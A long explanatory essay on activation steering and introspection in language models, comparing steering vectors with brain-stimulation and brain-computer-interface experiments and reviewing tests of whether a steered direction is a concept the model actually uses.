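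The model may also detect a disturbance in its activations without identifying it. Lindsey injected random vectors, and Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, but only when the vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as normal ones. With both random and reversed vectors, the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern and were probably guesses. The model was also vague without an explanation of the experiment. When asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without, but only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the concept.

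Detecting a disturbance could still be a limited kind of self-monitoring. But the model might instead infer the disturbance from the prompt, because ordinary text can look improbable when the activations have changed. Macar and colleagues cite evidence from open models that this inference explains some of the detections, but not all.

Whether any of this counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require that a model learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. They asked models about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly tokens are sampled. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one. Lindsey finds the stricter definition compelling and sees the rule that a model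 must report the injection before naming the concept as a step towards it. An outsider who reads only the text can't know about the injection at that point.

### Mixed results across models

Replications have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes by Lindsey's criteria, even after a search over layers and strengths. Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model, does detect injections, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

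*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) is the broadest review so far and repeats earlier experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. Many models also deny having any mental states, which makes a "no" hard to interpret. Shiller concludes that the case for introspection is generally weaker than it seemed, but that no definite answer is possible yet. This conclusion partly assumes that current training is unlikely to produce introspection, so someone who expected models to develop it could accept the same data and be less sceptical.

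Shiller also notes that outsiders can't run these tests on the leading closed models, which are the most plausible candidates for introspection. If open models produce similar results without introspecting, it is up to the laboratories to show that their models are different.

A laboratory could measure how much an injection shifts the scores of "yes" and "no" in its best model, both on the injection question and on unrelated questions about which the model is equally unsure. It could repeat the measurement with random vectors of the same length, and on copies of the model from before and after preference training. It could also look for the gates found in Gemma. If the same shift appeared on unrelated questions, the 20% success rate of Opus 4.1 would be much weaker evidence of self-monitoring.

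## How far does the comparison with a brain-computer interface hold?

A brain-computer interface can read from the brain by recording nerve cells, or write to it by stimulating them. Most of today's interfaces only read, as a probe or the J-lens does in a language model. Steering writes to the model, so its closest counterparts are experiments in which researchers stimulated nerve cells and observed what an animal or a patient did.

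### Cells that respond to one person

Some human nerve cells look a lot like the "bridge" neuron of the thought experiment. Researchers found them in patients with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons had placed electrodes deep in the brain to locate the source of the seizures. These electrodes had fine wires that can pick up the firing of individual cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed eight of these patients around 90 pictures per session and recorded 993 units, each a single cell or a few cells whose signals couldn't be separated. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object.

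One cell fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. A third unit responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House, so its activity matched what the patient believed the picture showed. The Golden Gate feature in Claude 3 Sonnet similarly responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

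Quian Quiroga and colleagues thought it likely that each of these cells represents more than one class of images, because otherwise they would have been very lucky to find a picture that activated it. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things, and half an hour of pictures covers very little of what might activate a cell. The researchers only recorded the cells, so their study could not show what the patient would have experienced if the Aniston cell had fired without a picture.

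Five years later, Moran Cerf and colleagues let patients control such cells, in *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010). According to Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, they chose four cells in each of 12 patients, and each cell responded to a different image, such as one of Marilyn Monroe. The patient then saw two of the images superimposed and tried to bring out one by thinking about it. A computer decoded the cells' firing and used it to make one image clearer and the other fainter.

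Patients succeeded in about 70% of trials. Some pictured the image, while others repeated its name aloud. Abbott adds in *'Marilyn Monroe' neuron aids mind control* that the success rate fell below a third when patients couldn't see the result on the screen. The computer also only read from the cells and changed the picture. The patients changed the firing of their cells themselves. In a language model, the nearest equivalent is telling Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits and watching "orange" appear in the J-lens.

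### Stimulating a direction of motion

The clearest case of writing to a brain comes from experiments on monkeys. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) trained monkeys to watch a cloud of dots and show which of two opposite directions it was moving in by looking at one of two lights. The researchers controlled the difficulty by changing how many dots moved together while the rest jumped about at random. In a randomly chosen half of the trials, they passed a weak current through an electrode in area MT, a part of the visual cortex where more than 90% of the nerve cells respond to a particular direction of motion. They chose the two directions so that one was the direction the cells at the electrode responded to most strongly.

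The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys. At 29 of the 30, it made the monkey choose the cells' preferred direction more often. In simplified form, if $p$ is the probability of that choice,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,(c + s)$$

Here $c$ is the percentage of dots moving in the preferred direction, negative if they move the other way, and $k$ is the monkey's sensitivity to motion. The effect of the current, $s$, is in the same units as $c$. It was 7.7 in one experiment and 20.1 in another, so the second current had about the same effect as making another fifth of the dots move in the preferred direction. With a made-up sensitivity of $k = 0.1$, that current would raise the probability from 50% to 88% for a completely random display. If 20.1% of the dots moved the other way, the probability would return to 50%.

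Bigelow and colleagues found much the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where a steering vector could replace some of the examples in the prompt. In both cases, the intervention adds to the evidence for one answer, and opposing evidence can cancel its effect.

The monkey experiment worked because neighbouring cells in MT respond most strongly to similar directions of motion. An electrode stimulates the cells around its tip, so it can strengthen the signal for one direction only if the cells for that direction lie close together. In one case, the researchers biased a monkey's choices in opposite directions from two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart. A steering vector doesn't need this layout, since the experimenter can change any combination of neurons. If the brain's cells for "bridge" were scattered among cells for other things, a single electrode would have trouble activating "bridge"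 alone.

### Distorted faces and a false memory

One advantage of stimulating a person's brain is that the person can describe the effect. Medical Xpress' *Precisely targeted electrical brain stimulation alters perception of faces, study finds* (2012) describes a patient at Stanford, Ron Blackwell, who had electrodes over two clusters of nerve cells that respond more strongly to faces than to things such as hands, cars or flowers. When the neurologist Josef Parvizi passed a current between these electrodes, Parvizi's face seemed to warp. "You just turned into somebody else," Blackwell told him. "Your face metamorphosed." The face looked normal again as soon as the current stopped. Other objects in the room did not look distorted, and neither pretend stimulation nor a current through other electrodes nearby changed how the face looked.

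The current distorted a face that Blackwell was already looking at, which is very different from making him think of a particular person. Later studies also found that a region's response to faces doesn't reliably predict what stimulating it will do. In *Electrical stimulation of the left and right human fusiform gyrus* (2014), only stimulation on the right side of the brain changed how faces looked. Stimulating regions on the left that responded strongly to faces produced other visual effects, such as flashes of light. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports that stimulating some face-selective sites distorted faces while stimulating others did not, though it describes these bedside tests as anecdotal. Experimenters have the same problem with language models, where the texts that activate a feature or neuron may be a poor guide to its effect on the output.

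In mice, researchers can select cells by what they respond to and activate only those. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, used mice whose recently active cells produced a light-sensitive protein unless a drug in their food prevented it. They took the mice off the drug, let them explore box A, and then put them back on the drug, so that mainly the cells active in A carried the protein. The next day, they gave the mice electric shocks in box B while shining light into the hippocampus to reactivate the cells from A. Afterwards the mice froze in fear in A, where they had never received a shock, but not in box C. Mice without the light-sensitive protein didn't freeze in A.

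The experiment read from the cells by marking the active ones, then wrote to them with light. Of all the brain experiments here, it comes closest to finding a concept direction and adding it back. But it changed the brain for days at least, and perhaps permanently, because the mice learned something while the light was on. A steering vector doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect doesn't outlast the conversation.

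The method worked in one part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, but failed in another, CA1. The sets of cells activated by different boxes overlapped by about 1% in the dentate gyrus, compared with 30% in CA1. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that memories in CA1 depend more on when cells fire than on which cells fire. If they are right, turning on the right cells would not be enough to reproduce the memory.

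### What is easier in a model

Each electrode in Blackwell's brain picked up the combined activity of perhaps half a million nerve cells, more than the 442,368 neurons in all of Qwen3-8B, although a nerve cell is far more complicated than a neuron in a model. The current in the monkey experiment was much more local, directly activating cells within about 0.085 millimetres of the electrode's tip, but Newsome and colleagues still couldn't say exactly which ones. The effect of stimulation also spreads beyond the cells the current reaches. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient in whom stimulating one face-selective region weakened the response to faces in several distant ones, some in the other half of the brain. The effect of a steering vector spreads too, but the experimenter knows exactly what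 was added and can record everything that follows.

With a model, the experimenter can also repeat a run from exactly the same starting point, with and without the vector. If the random choices in sampling are the same too, the vector accounts for the whole difference, apart from tiny rounding errors. A brain is never in quite the same state twice, so Newsome and colleagues had to mix many trials with and without current and compare the averages. Ramirez and colleagues needed separate groups of mice for their comparisons, because they could not return a mouse to its state before the first shock.

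The strength is also easier to choose in a model, because trying another value takes only another run. The monkeys received a standard current of 10 microamperes, and the researchers found out only afterwards how many moving dots would have had the same effect. None of these brain experiments had an equivalent of a negative steering strength, which turns a concept down by a chosen amount. Doctors stimulating a patient's brain also have to avoid causing a seizure, whereas steering a model too strongly towards "bridge" only spoils its output.

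### Can the subject report the change?

Blackwell noticed the change at once and described it in detail, but as a change in Parvizi's face. Reporting an altered experience is different from detecting that someone has altered it. Similarly, Golden Gate Claude could talk about the bridge at length without reporting that it was being steered. Checking whether a model can detect the interference itself requires a test like Lindsey's concept injection.

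Blackwell's report is easier to trust than a steered model's in one respect. The electrodes were over brain regions that process faces, and Blackwell described the effect using other regions, which the experimenters weren't targeting. A vector added to a model's residual stream goes directly into the layers that produce its report, so a steered model's remarks about itself are weak evidence on their own.

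The monkeys could give only one of two answers, so we don't know whether they noticed anything strange. Newsome and colleagues argue that the current at least changed the monkeys' information about motion and did not just trigger an eye movement. The eye movement needed to choose the preferred direction varied from site to site, and the current did little when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated cells cover.

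### One pass through the layers

In a transformer, a vector added at layer 20 can influence layer 10 only through the tokens the model writes afterward. But brain regions send signals in both directions, so a stimulated region soon gets signals back from the regions it affects. In the patient with several stimulated face regions, regions further forward affected those further back, and vice versa.

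The order of a model's layers may still partly correspond to the order in which the brain processes language over time. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* used word vectors from each layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 to predict electrical brain activity in people listening to language. In Broca's area, a region involved in language, the sequence of layers matched the sequence of activity. This similarity is in the order of processing, and the model still lacks the brain's feedback loops.

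Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists whom Anthropic invited to comment on its J-space study, call the lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference from the brain. They mention two things that may reduce this difference: the layers can carry out steps in sequence, and each token the model writes goes back into it. A model asked to talk to itself can produce something like a wandering train of thought. But the model is inactive between requests, whereas a brain stays active at rest.

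### J-space and the brain's workspace

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the J-space study. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised systems that we are unaware of, such as those that recognise faces or parse sentences. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared "global workspace", where all these systems can read it. In this theory, being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace.

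Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, find many of the same properties in J-space. Its contents are few, many parts of the model can use them, and they matter much more for flexible reasoning than for routine tasks. The model can also report them, but this isn't independent evidence for the comparison, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-lens directions for exactly that reason. The other properties are more informative because the definition of the J-lens doesn't require them. Dehaene and Naccache are especially struck by the coordinate swap. They call this kind of experiment "a dream for neuroscientists", and none of the brain experiments above comes close to it.

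They also suggested tests from research on people. In one, based on a test of conscious control, Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. It then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the middle band barely affected how well Claude named France, but it made Claude fail about five times as often when it had to avoid France. The model apparently needs the concept in J-space to avoid giving the obvious answer. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the role of the prefrontal cortex in people and other primates.

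Another test measures whether a model can connect two things across a gap. For example, "violin" at the start of a sequence might always predict "river" at the end, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. In preliminary results, ablating J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. Animals show a similar difference. They can learn without awareness that one signal predicts another if the two overlap in time, but according to the theory they need conscious access to bridge a gap of a second or two.

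Dehaene and Naccache also stress several differences:

- **Entry into the workspace.** In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either sets off widespread, self-amplifying activity or dies away. The experiment with mixed country names suggests something similar in Claude, but they consider this "ignition" not yet fully demonstrated.
- **Capacity.** The 25 or so active J-lens directions exceed the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, although many of them overlap in meaning.
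- **Dedicated cells.** The theory predicts that the brain's workspace relies on large nerve cells with long connections. J-space uses the same neurons as everything else in the model.
- **Body and memory.** Claude has no body, and a conversation doesn't change its weights, so it has no lasting memory of its own past in the way a person does.

The third difference matters most for the bridge device. If the brain has special workspace cells, a device might target them by location or type, whereas in a model the experimenter has to find a direction. However, recent recordings from the prefrontal cortex are tentative evidence that brains use overlapping patterns too. If they do, knowing the right cells would not be enough in a brain either.

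The commentators discussed drafts with Lindsey and suggested some of the experiments, so the commentary is not entirely independent of the study. They conclude that Claude has many of the functional ingredients of consciousness, but warn against drawing close parallels with the human mind. Whether it feels like anything to be Claude is a further question, which they expect to lose its force once science has explained how conscious information is processed. Many philosophers would disagree, but the comparison of mechanisms doesn't depend on the answer.

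### Interfaces that read speech

Current speech interfaces turn brain activity into language, whereas the thought experiment puts a word into the user's mind. The Transmitter's *How BCIs reveal the speaking brain* (2026) explains how long-term implants help people with conditions such as epilepsy or the nerve disease ALS to function, while also showing researchers how the brain plans and produces speech. *High-fidelity neural speech reconstruction through an efficient acoustic-linguistic dual-pathway framework* reconstructs speech from the signals of electrodes on the brain's surface, using one pathway for its sound and another for its words. The review *Imagined Speech Brain–Computer Interface* covers systems that try to recover words or sentences that a person only imagines saying.

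Brain-computer interfaces that decode language often use a language model to produce fluent sentences, which makes it harder to tell how much came from the brain. *Brain-CLIPLM* separates decoding from sentence writing. It first decodes an ordered list of keywords from EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and then gives the list to Llama 2 as ordinary text. Llama 2 adds the small words, grammar and other details that the recording is unlikely to contain.

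### Brain recordings as input to a language model

A more literal connection gives the model vectors made directly from brain activity instead of keywords. *BrainLLM* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2023) did this with fMRI, which tracks brain activity indirectly through blood flow. People read or listened to text in a scanner. For each short stretch, typically 3 to 10 words, a small network called an adapter turned the scan into vectors of the same length as Llama 2's input embeddings. Llama 2 received these together with the embeddings of the preceding text and wrote a continuation.

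The researchers left Llama 2's weights unchanged and trained only the adapter $A_\theta$, separately for each person. If $b$ is the scan, $x$ the preceding text and $y$ the words that the person read or heard, the aim is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\sum_t \log P\left(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x,\, A_\theta(b)\right)$$

A steering vector can be trained with nearly the same aim. But the adapter computes new vectors from each scan and feeds them into the model at the input instead of in a middle layer. Like the half-France, half-China embeddings that Gurnee and colleagues fed to Claude, these vectors don't have to correspond to any token in the vocabulary.

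As a control, the researchers gave the model scans from the wrong moments. They then counted how often the right scan gave the true words a higher probability than the control did, where chance would be 50%:

| Dataset | People | With preceding text | Without preceding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | 5 | 64.9% | 88.9% |
| Huth | 8 | 78.9% | 88.2% |
| Narratives | 28 | 66.5% | 67.3% |

The scans give the model some information about the text. They help most with words that Llama 2 rates as unlikely, and more with concrete words than with words like "the". After "A wall is a", the model given the right scan wrote "structure that defines and sometimes protects an area", almost exactly what the person had read. With a wrong scan, it wrote about stone, brick and concrete.

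Most results were less impressive than this selected example. In the Huth data, the word error rate was 89.2% with the right scans and 91.1% with the wrong ones. Human raters preferred the text from the right scans in 48.4% of comparisons and the control in 39.2%, and couldn't decide in the rest. When there was no preceding text, the right scans had a bigger advantage over the wrong ones, but the generated text was less like the original.

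Ye and colleagues published BrainLLM in a journal in 2025 as *Generative language reconstruction from brain recordings*. *Language Reconstruction with Brain Predictive Coding from fMRI Data* (Yin, Ye and Li, 2026) describes a later system that does better than other current decoders on several measures. BrainLLM performed better with larger language models and with more data per person, so the error rates may have room to fall. But its participants were taking in text that someone else had written, so we can't tell from the results how well the method would work on their own thoughts.

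The system sends information from the person's brain to the model, but not back. It could be brought closer to the thought experiment by training the adapter to produce a vector for a middle layer, then adding that vector while the model writes something unrelated, such as a soup recipe. If the person thought of a bridge and the recipe mentioned one, repeating the test with scans from the wrong moments would show whether the mention depended on the person's brain activity.

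## Does successful steering show that the model uses that direction?

Adding a vector $v$ can make a model write about bridges even if the model normally represents bridges in some other way. In the toy model with three numbers per token, only the third number marks a text as being about bridges, and steering along (0, 0, 1) made the word "bridge" much more likely. The second number has the same average in texts with and without bridges, but steering along (0, 2, 0) with the same strength has exactly the same effect, because the unembedding vector of "bridge" is (0, 0.5, 1). Someone who saw only the steered text could not tell which of the two directions had been used.

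Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the same argument for real models. Let $J$ be the Jacobian from the steered layer to the token scores on a given text, so that steering changes the scores by about $\alpha J v$. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some direction $v_0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ steers just as $v$ does. A real model has more tokens than dimensions, so there may be no direction with exactly zero effect, but many directions have very little.

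Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. In Llama 3.1 8B, two sentiment vectors, found by different methods and about 123 degrees apart, gave similar scores, but so would two vectors that barely steer. A LessWrong author, jacob g w, had reported in 2024 that several distinct steering vectors can produce very similar behaviour.

### Tests for whether a direction is the model's own

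Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a definition of representation with two testable conditions. A part of a model represents a concept if both the part becomes active when the concept occurs in the input and changing that part changes the role the concept plays in the output.

To check the first, an experimenter compares the activation's component along $v$ on texts with and without the concept. In the toy model, the third number passes this check and the second fails. But the experimenter has to know what to look for. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models to do tasks such as giving a word's past tense, using vectors made from the differences between prompts with correct and incorrect worked examples. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens hardly ever showed the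 right answer at any layer. The vectors also decoded to incoherent lists of tokens. Nadaf concludes that they carry an instruction rather than an answer. However, they worked best in early layers, where the logit lens is unreliable, so a better lens might have revealed more.

The second test is to remove the component along $v$ and see whether the model gets worse at tasks that require the concept. If it does, that is evidence the model was using the direction. If it doesn't, the concept may be available elsewhere, as with the facts that Shone and Dunlap could disrupt only by changing many neurons.

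Random directions of the same length should have much less effect than $v$, as they did when Hsu and colleagues tested ordinary steering. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, also require a comparison with a similar concept. For example, a "Paris" direction has to raise the probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words, and a "Tokyo" direction has to lower it. A vector that only makes the model talk about cities in general would fail this test.

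Even a direction that passes all of these tests might only make certain words more likely. Steering should therefore also change the model's inferences, as when replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in the model's answer. If an experimenter replaces "bridge" with "tunnel", the model should say that the road goes under the river instead of over it.

### A direction that passes by accident

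These tests can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a paper from 2023, examines activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. A small network, adapted from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), shows the problem. Its input $x$ is 0 or 1, and its activation has three numbers:

| Number | Value on real inputs | Effect on the output |
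|---|---|---|
| First | $x$ | None |
| Second | Always 0 | Adds twice its value |
| Third | $x$ | Adds its value |

The network's output is $x$, and the third number alone is responsible for it. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves out the third number. Copying the component along this direction from a run with $x = 1$ into a run with $x = 0$ still changes the output to 1, because the activation goes from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Copying the third number instead would give the same output.

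The direction also passes the first two tests. The first number makes it active when $x$ is 1, and removing the direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which lowers the output to 0. The paper's remedy is to drop the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, here the first number, and patch along what is left. The second number is 0 in both runs, so this patch has no effect and the apparent success disappears.

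### One direction, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) reports two experiments on common language models and ordinary steering tasks. In the first, gradient descent found one direction $v_1$ and four strengths $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$ such that adding $\alpha_i v_1$ steers the model towards task $i$ alone. One task was writing with negative sentiment. In the second, two vectors each steer towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

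Later layers can produce such effects because neurons have thresholds. Suppose three neurons read the amount $\alpha$ of a direction and a later layer combines them as

$$b(\alpha) = \max(0, \alpha - 1) - 2\max(0, \alpha - 2) + \max(0, \alpha - 3)$$

This is 1 at a strength of 2 and 0 at any strength below 1 or above 3. Three more neurons with higher thresholds could respond only to strengths between 4 and 6 and promote something else. A neuron can also respond to the sum of two vectors but to neither alone. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ have length one and are at right angles, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\, h \cdot (v_1 + v_2) - 1.5)$ stays off when the experimenter adds either vector to an activation of zero, but turns on for their sum. A real model has thousands of neurons in every layer, so an optimiser can exploit many thresholds.

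Hewitt's first experiment contradicts the linear representation hypothesis's claim that a longer component means more of the same concept. The second experiment contradicts its claim that concepts combine by addition. The bridge device relies on both claims.

The experiments don't rule out the weak version of the hypothesis, because some directions may still behave linearly, as Hewitt acknowledges. They show that exceptions exist but don't measure how common they are. A vector that brings in bridges at a strength of 4 might therefore do something else at 8, or when combined with a vector for "winter", so an experimenter has to check.

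### Are optimised vectors unnatural?

One objection is that gradient descent can find vectors that no real text would produce, so their odd behaviour is weak evidence of how the model represents concepts. Hewitt replies that averages of activations in a space of thousands of dimensions are also odd, and that SAE features are no more natural. Vectors trained by gradient descent also steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt accepts that a definition of "natural" that excludes the counterexamples may exist, but argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should provide one and show that it excludes them.

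*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of interventions push activations away from those that real inputs produce, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. Plain steering moves an activation in a straight line, while the natural activations may lie on a curve. If the days of the week form a ring, for instance, the midpoint between two days on opposite sides is near the centre, which doesn't represent any day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that follows the curve instead.

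The better steering from optimised vectors is a weaker argument, because training can reward effects that the model doesn't normally produce. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studied distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying the component along it from one text to another changes the answer. In a test with film reviews on Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying this single component just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation. To a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and the trained part 3, the rest has an effect of about −2. The training had found a direction whose effect the rest of the activation normally counteracts. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the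 whole activation instead of rewarding ever larger effects.

Optimisation can also find pathways that the model never uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the later layers out of their usual range. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". When DAS was allowed to use the planted pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on this task depended mainly on them for three of the four kinds of pathway.

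In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information. So the objection describes a real risk, but we don't know that it applies to Hewitt's vectors.

Closeness to natural activations isn't a good enough definition of "natural" either. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful interventions. Liu and Chen got better results with a test applied later in the network. They restrict each later neuron to its range on ordinary texts with the same answer, then measure how much of the intervention's effect remains. This test can miss a pathway in which every neuron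 stays within its range and only the combination is unusual, but running it on Hewitt's vectors at all four strengths would be a good way to settle part of the dispute.

### Which part of an averaged vector does the work?

Finding a vector by averaging avoids the problems of optimisation, but most of the vector may contribute little to the effect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues split averaged concept vectors and found that the J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance but produced most of the effect when the model had to name an item it had thought of.

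A second experiment used two-step questions that depend on an unstated intermediate concept, such as China. The vector for each concept was the average activation over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different things about it, minus the average over all the intermediate concepts. Here the J-space part had about 10 to 15% of the variance. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fits the new concept ranked first, whereas the naming test had required only a place in the top five.

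| What the swap exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with re-entry into J-space blocked | 0% | 6% |

When the researchers held the concept's J-lens amounts at their original values in the later layers (last row), most of the remainder's effect disappeared. Apparently those layers had been using the remainder to rebuild the concept in J-space. The 28% is therefore not evidence that the remainder is a second, independent representation of the concept.

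If the whole vector has length 1 and its J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, that part has length $\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$ and the remainder has length 0.97, assuming the two are roughly at right angles. An experimenter who adds the whole vector therefore has to make it about four times as long as the J-space part alone to get the same push in J-space. The rest of the added vector changes the stream without doing much to make the model name the concept, which might be one reason why averaged vectors can spoil the text before they have the desired effect.

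So an averaged vector can steer successfully even when the model uses only a small part of it for the task, because the average also includes whatever reliably accompanies the concept in the chosen texts. The rest of the vector may still matter for other tasks, since Sonnet 4.5 kept writing fluent Spanish after a swap changed its answers about the language to French.

The comparison also somewhat favours J-space, because Ostrow and colleagues show that the J-lens picks out directions with large and consistent effects on the output. We would therefore expect the J-space part to do better at equal length. This objection applies less to the blocking experiment, because it tests the route by which the remainder acts. However, the boundary between J-space and the remainder may not be sharp. Viswanath split concept vectors in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the model's ability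 to report a concept rose smoothly with the number of J-lens directions included.

### Measurement errors across model families

Wu, Zhao and Chen audited steering in 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. A common procedure adds the raw difference of means at a fixed layer and strength, then measures the probability of the concept's first token. With this procedure, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer. But the same nominal strength changed the stream by 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. The trend disappeared when they corrected the strength, the measure of success, or the choice of layer and strength.

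They then counted how many concepts passed the tests with a related concept and random directions. In the first row below, they chose the layer and strength by hand. In the second, they chose them using some of the concepts and tested the others:

| Layer and strength | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

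With the better procedure, shown in the second row, the effect was clearly above zero at every model size. It showed no significant trend with size, though a moderate increase remains possible. The first row alone might suggest that steering fails in larger models. The rows come from somewhat different tests, so the individual differences between them are not exact.

Choosing neurons and testing them on the same texts also made them look more selective than they were. In one model, the neurons that best distinguished a concept separated it from other concepts by about 6 standard deviations on the texts used to choose them, but only about 2 on new texts. Increasing the activations of the most selective neurons degraded the output without introducing the concept, while steering with a direction across many neurons worked. Single neurons might still work for steering, because the researchers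 chose these by what activates them rather than by what they add to the residual stream.

The audit supports the claim that concept directions have specific effects on what a model writes. But it measures the probability of words such as "Paris", so it can't show whether the model also uses these directions to draw inferences.

### When a feature's name is wrong

The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that naming an SAE feature after the texts that activate it most strongly can mislead, even for the Golden Gate feature. By Anthropic's own ratings, the typical text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only at very high activations, which the post estimates from a graph to be less than 10% of cases. A reply argues that weak activations should count for less because removing them affects the model's predictions less.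 That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the feature a reliable detector of bridges. Golden Gate Claude ran with the feature far above its normal range, so the demonstration couldn't show what the feature does at ordinary levels.

Neurons have the same problem. Shone and Dunlap note that the automatic description of the neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts doesn't mention John, because the description covers only what activates the neuron.

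In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to test Anthropic's claims about features. They used published SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and they reproduced the basic results. A feature for coffee in layer 18 responded to texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they turned it up, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

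Another feature, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but also responded to "coffin". When the researchers turned it down in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature evidently represents the letters "coff", and its effect on the text matches what activates it, so only the label is wrong. It may represent letters because it is near the output, where the layers mostly determine the next token. Testing it only on texts about coffee would not have revealed the mistake.

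The labels also distinguished poorly between features. Three features in different layers had the identical label "references to coffee", but they responded to different words and had different effects when turned up. For each of five coffee features in layer 18, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fit its description, but four of the five responded more strongly to terms chosen for another feature. One, described as being for drinks such as wine and coffee, did not respond to the word "coffee" by itself but did respond to "cup of poison". Another feature, labelled as being about climate change, was active on almost 97% of tokens.

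The effect of steering also depended on its strength. Slightly turning up a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, with no mention of tennis. At twice that strength, the model wrote about tennis but then moved on to other sports.

These are selected examples from a small model with much smaller dictionaries than Anthropic's, so we can't use them to estimate what share of features have misleading names. The researchers suggest judging features by their steering effects instead of their labels. Tests of a supposed "bridge" feature should include texts where only the word or only the concept appears, such as a dentist fitting a bridge or a description of the Golden Gate Bridge that never uses the word.

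## Does steering show that a model understands a concept?

A model could have a direction for bridges that passes every test for being its own, and people would still disagree about whether the model understands what a bridge is. Part of the disagreement is about the word. "Understanding" can mean at least four things, and steering tells us much more about some of them than about others:

| Sense of "understanding" | What it would take for "bridge" | What steering can show |
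|---|---|---|
| Correct use in inference | Concluding that a tall ship can't pass a low bridge | A lot, if changing the concept changes the conclusions to match |
| An internal model | Keeping track of what a bridge spans and what it rests on | Something, if editing one part changes what follows from it |
| Connection to the world | The concept refers to actual bridges | Very little, because the edit and its effects stay within the model and its text |
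| Conscious grasp | Being aware of the thought of a bridge | At most, whether the model can report and use the concept |

### When does an activation represent something?

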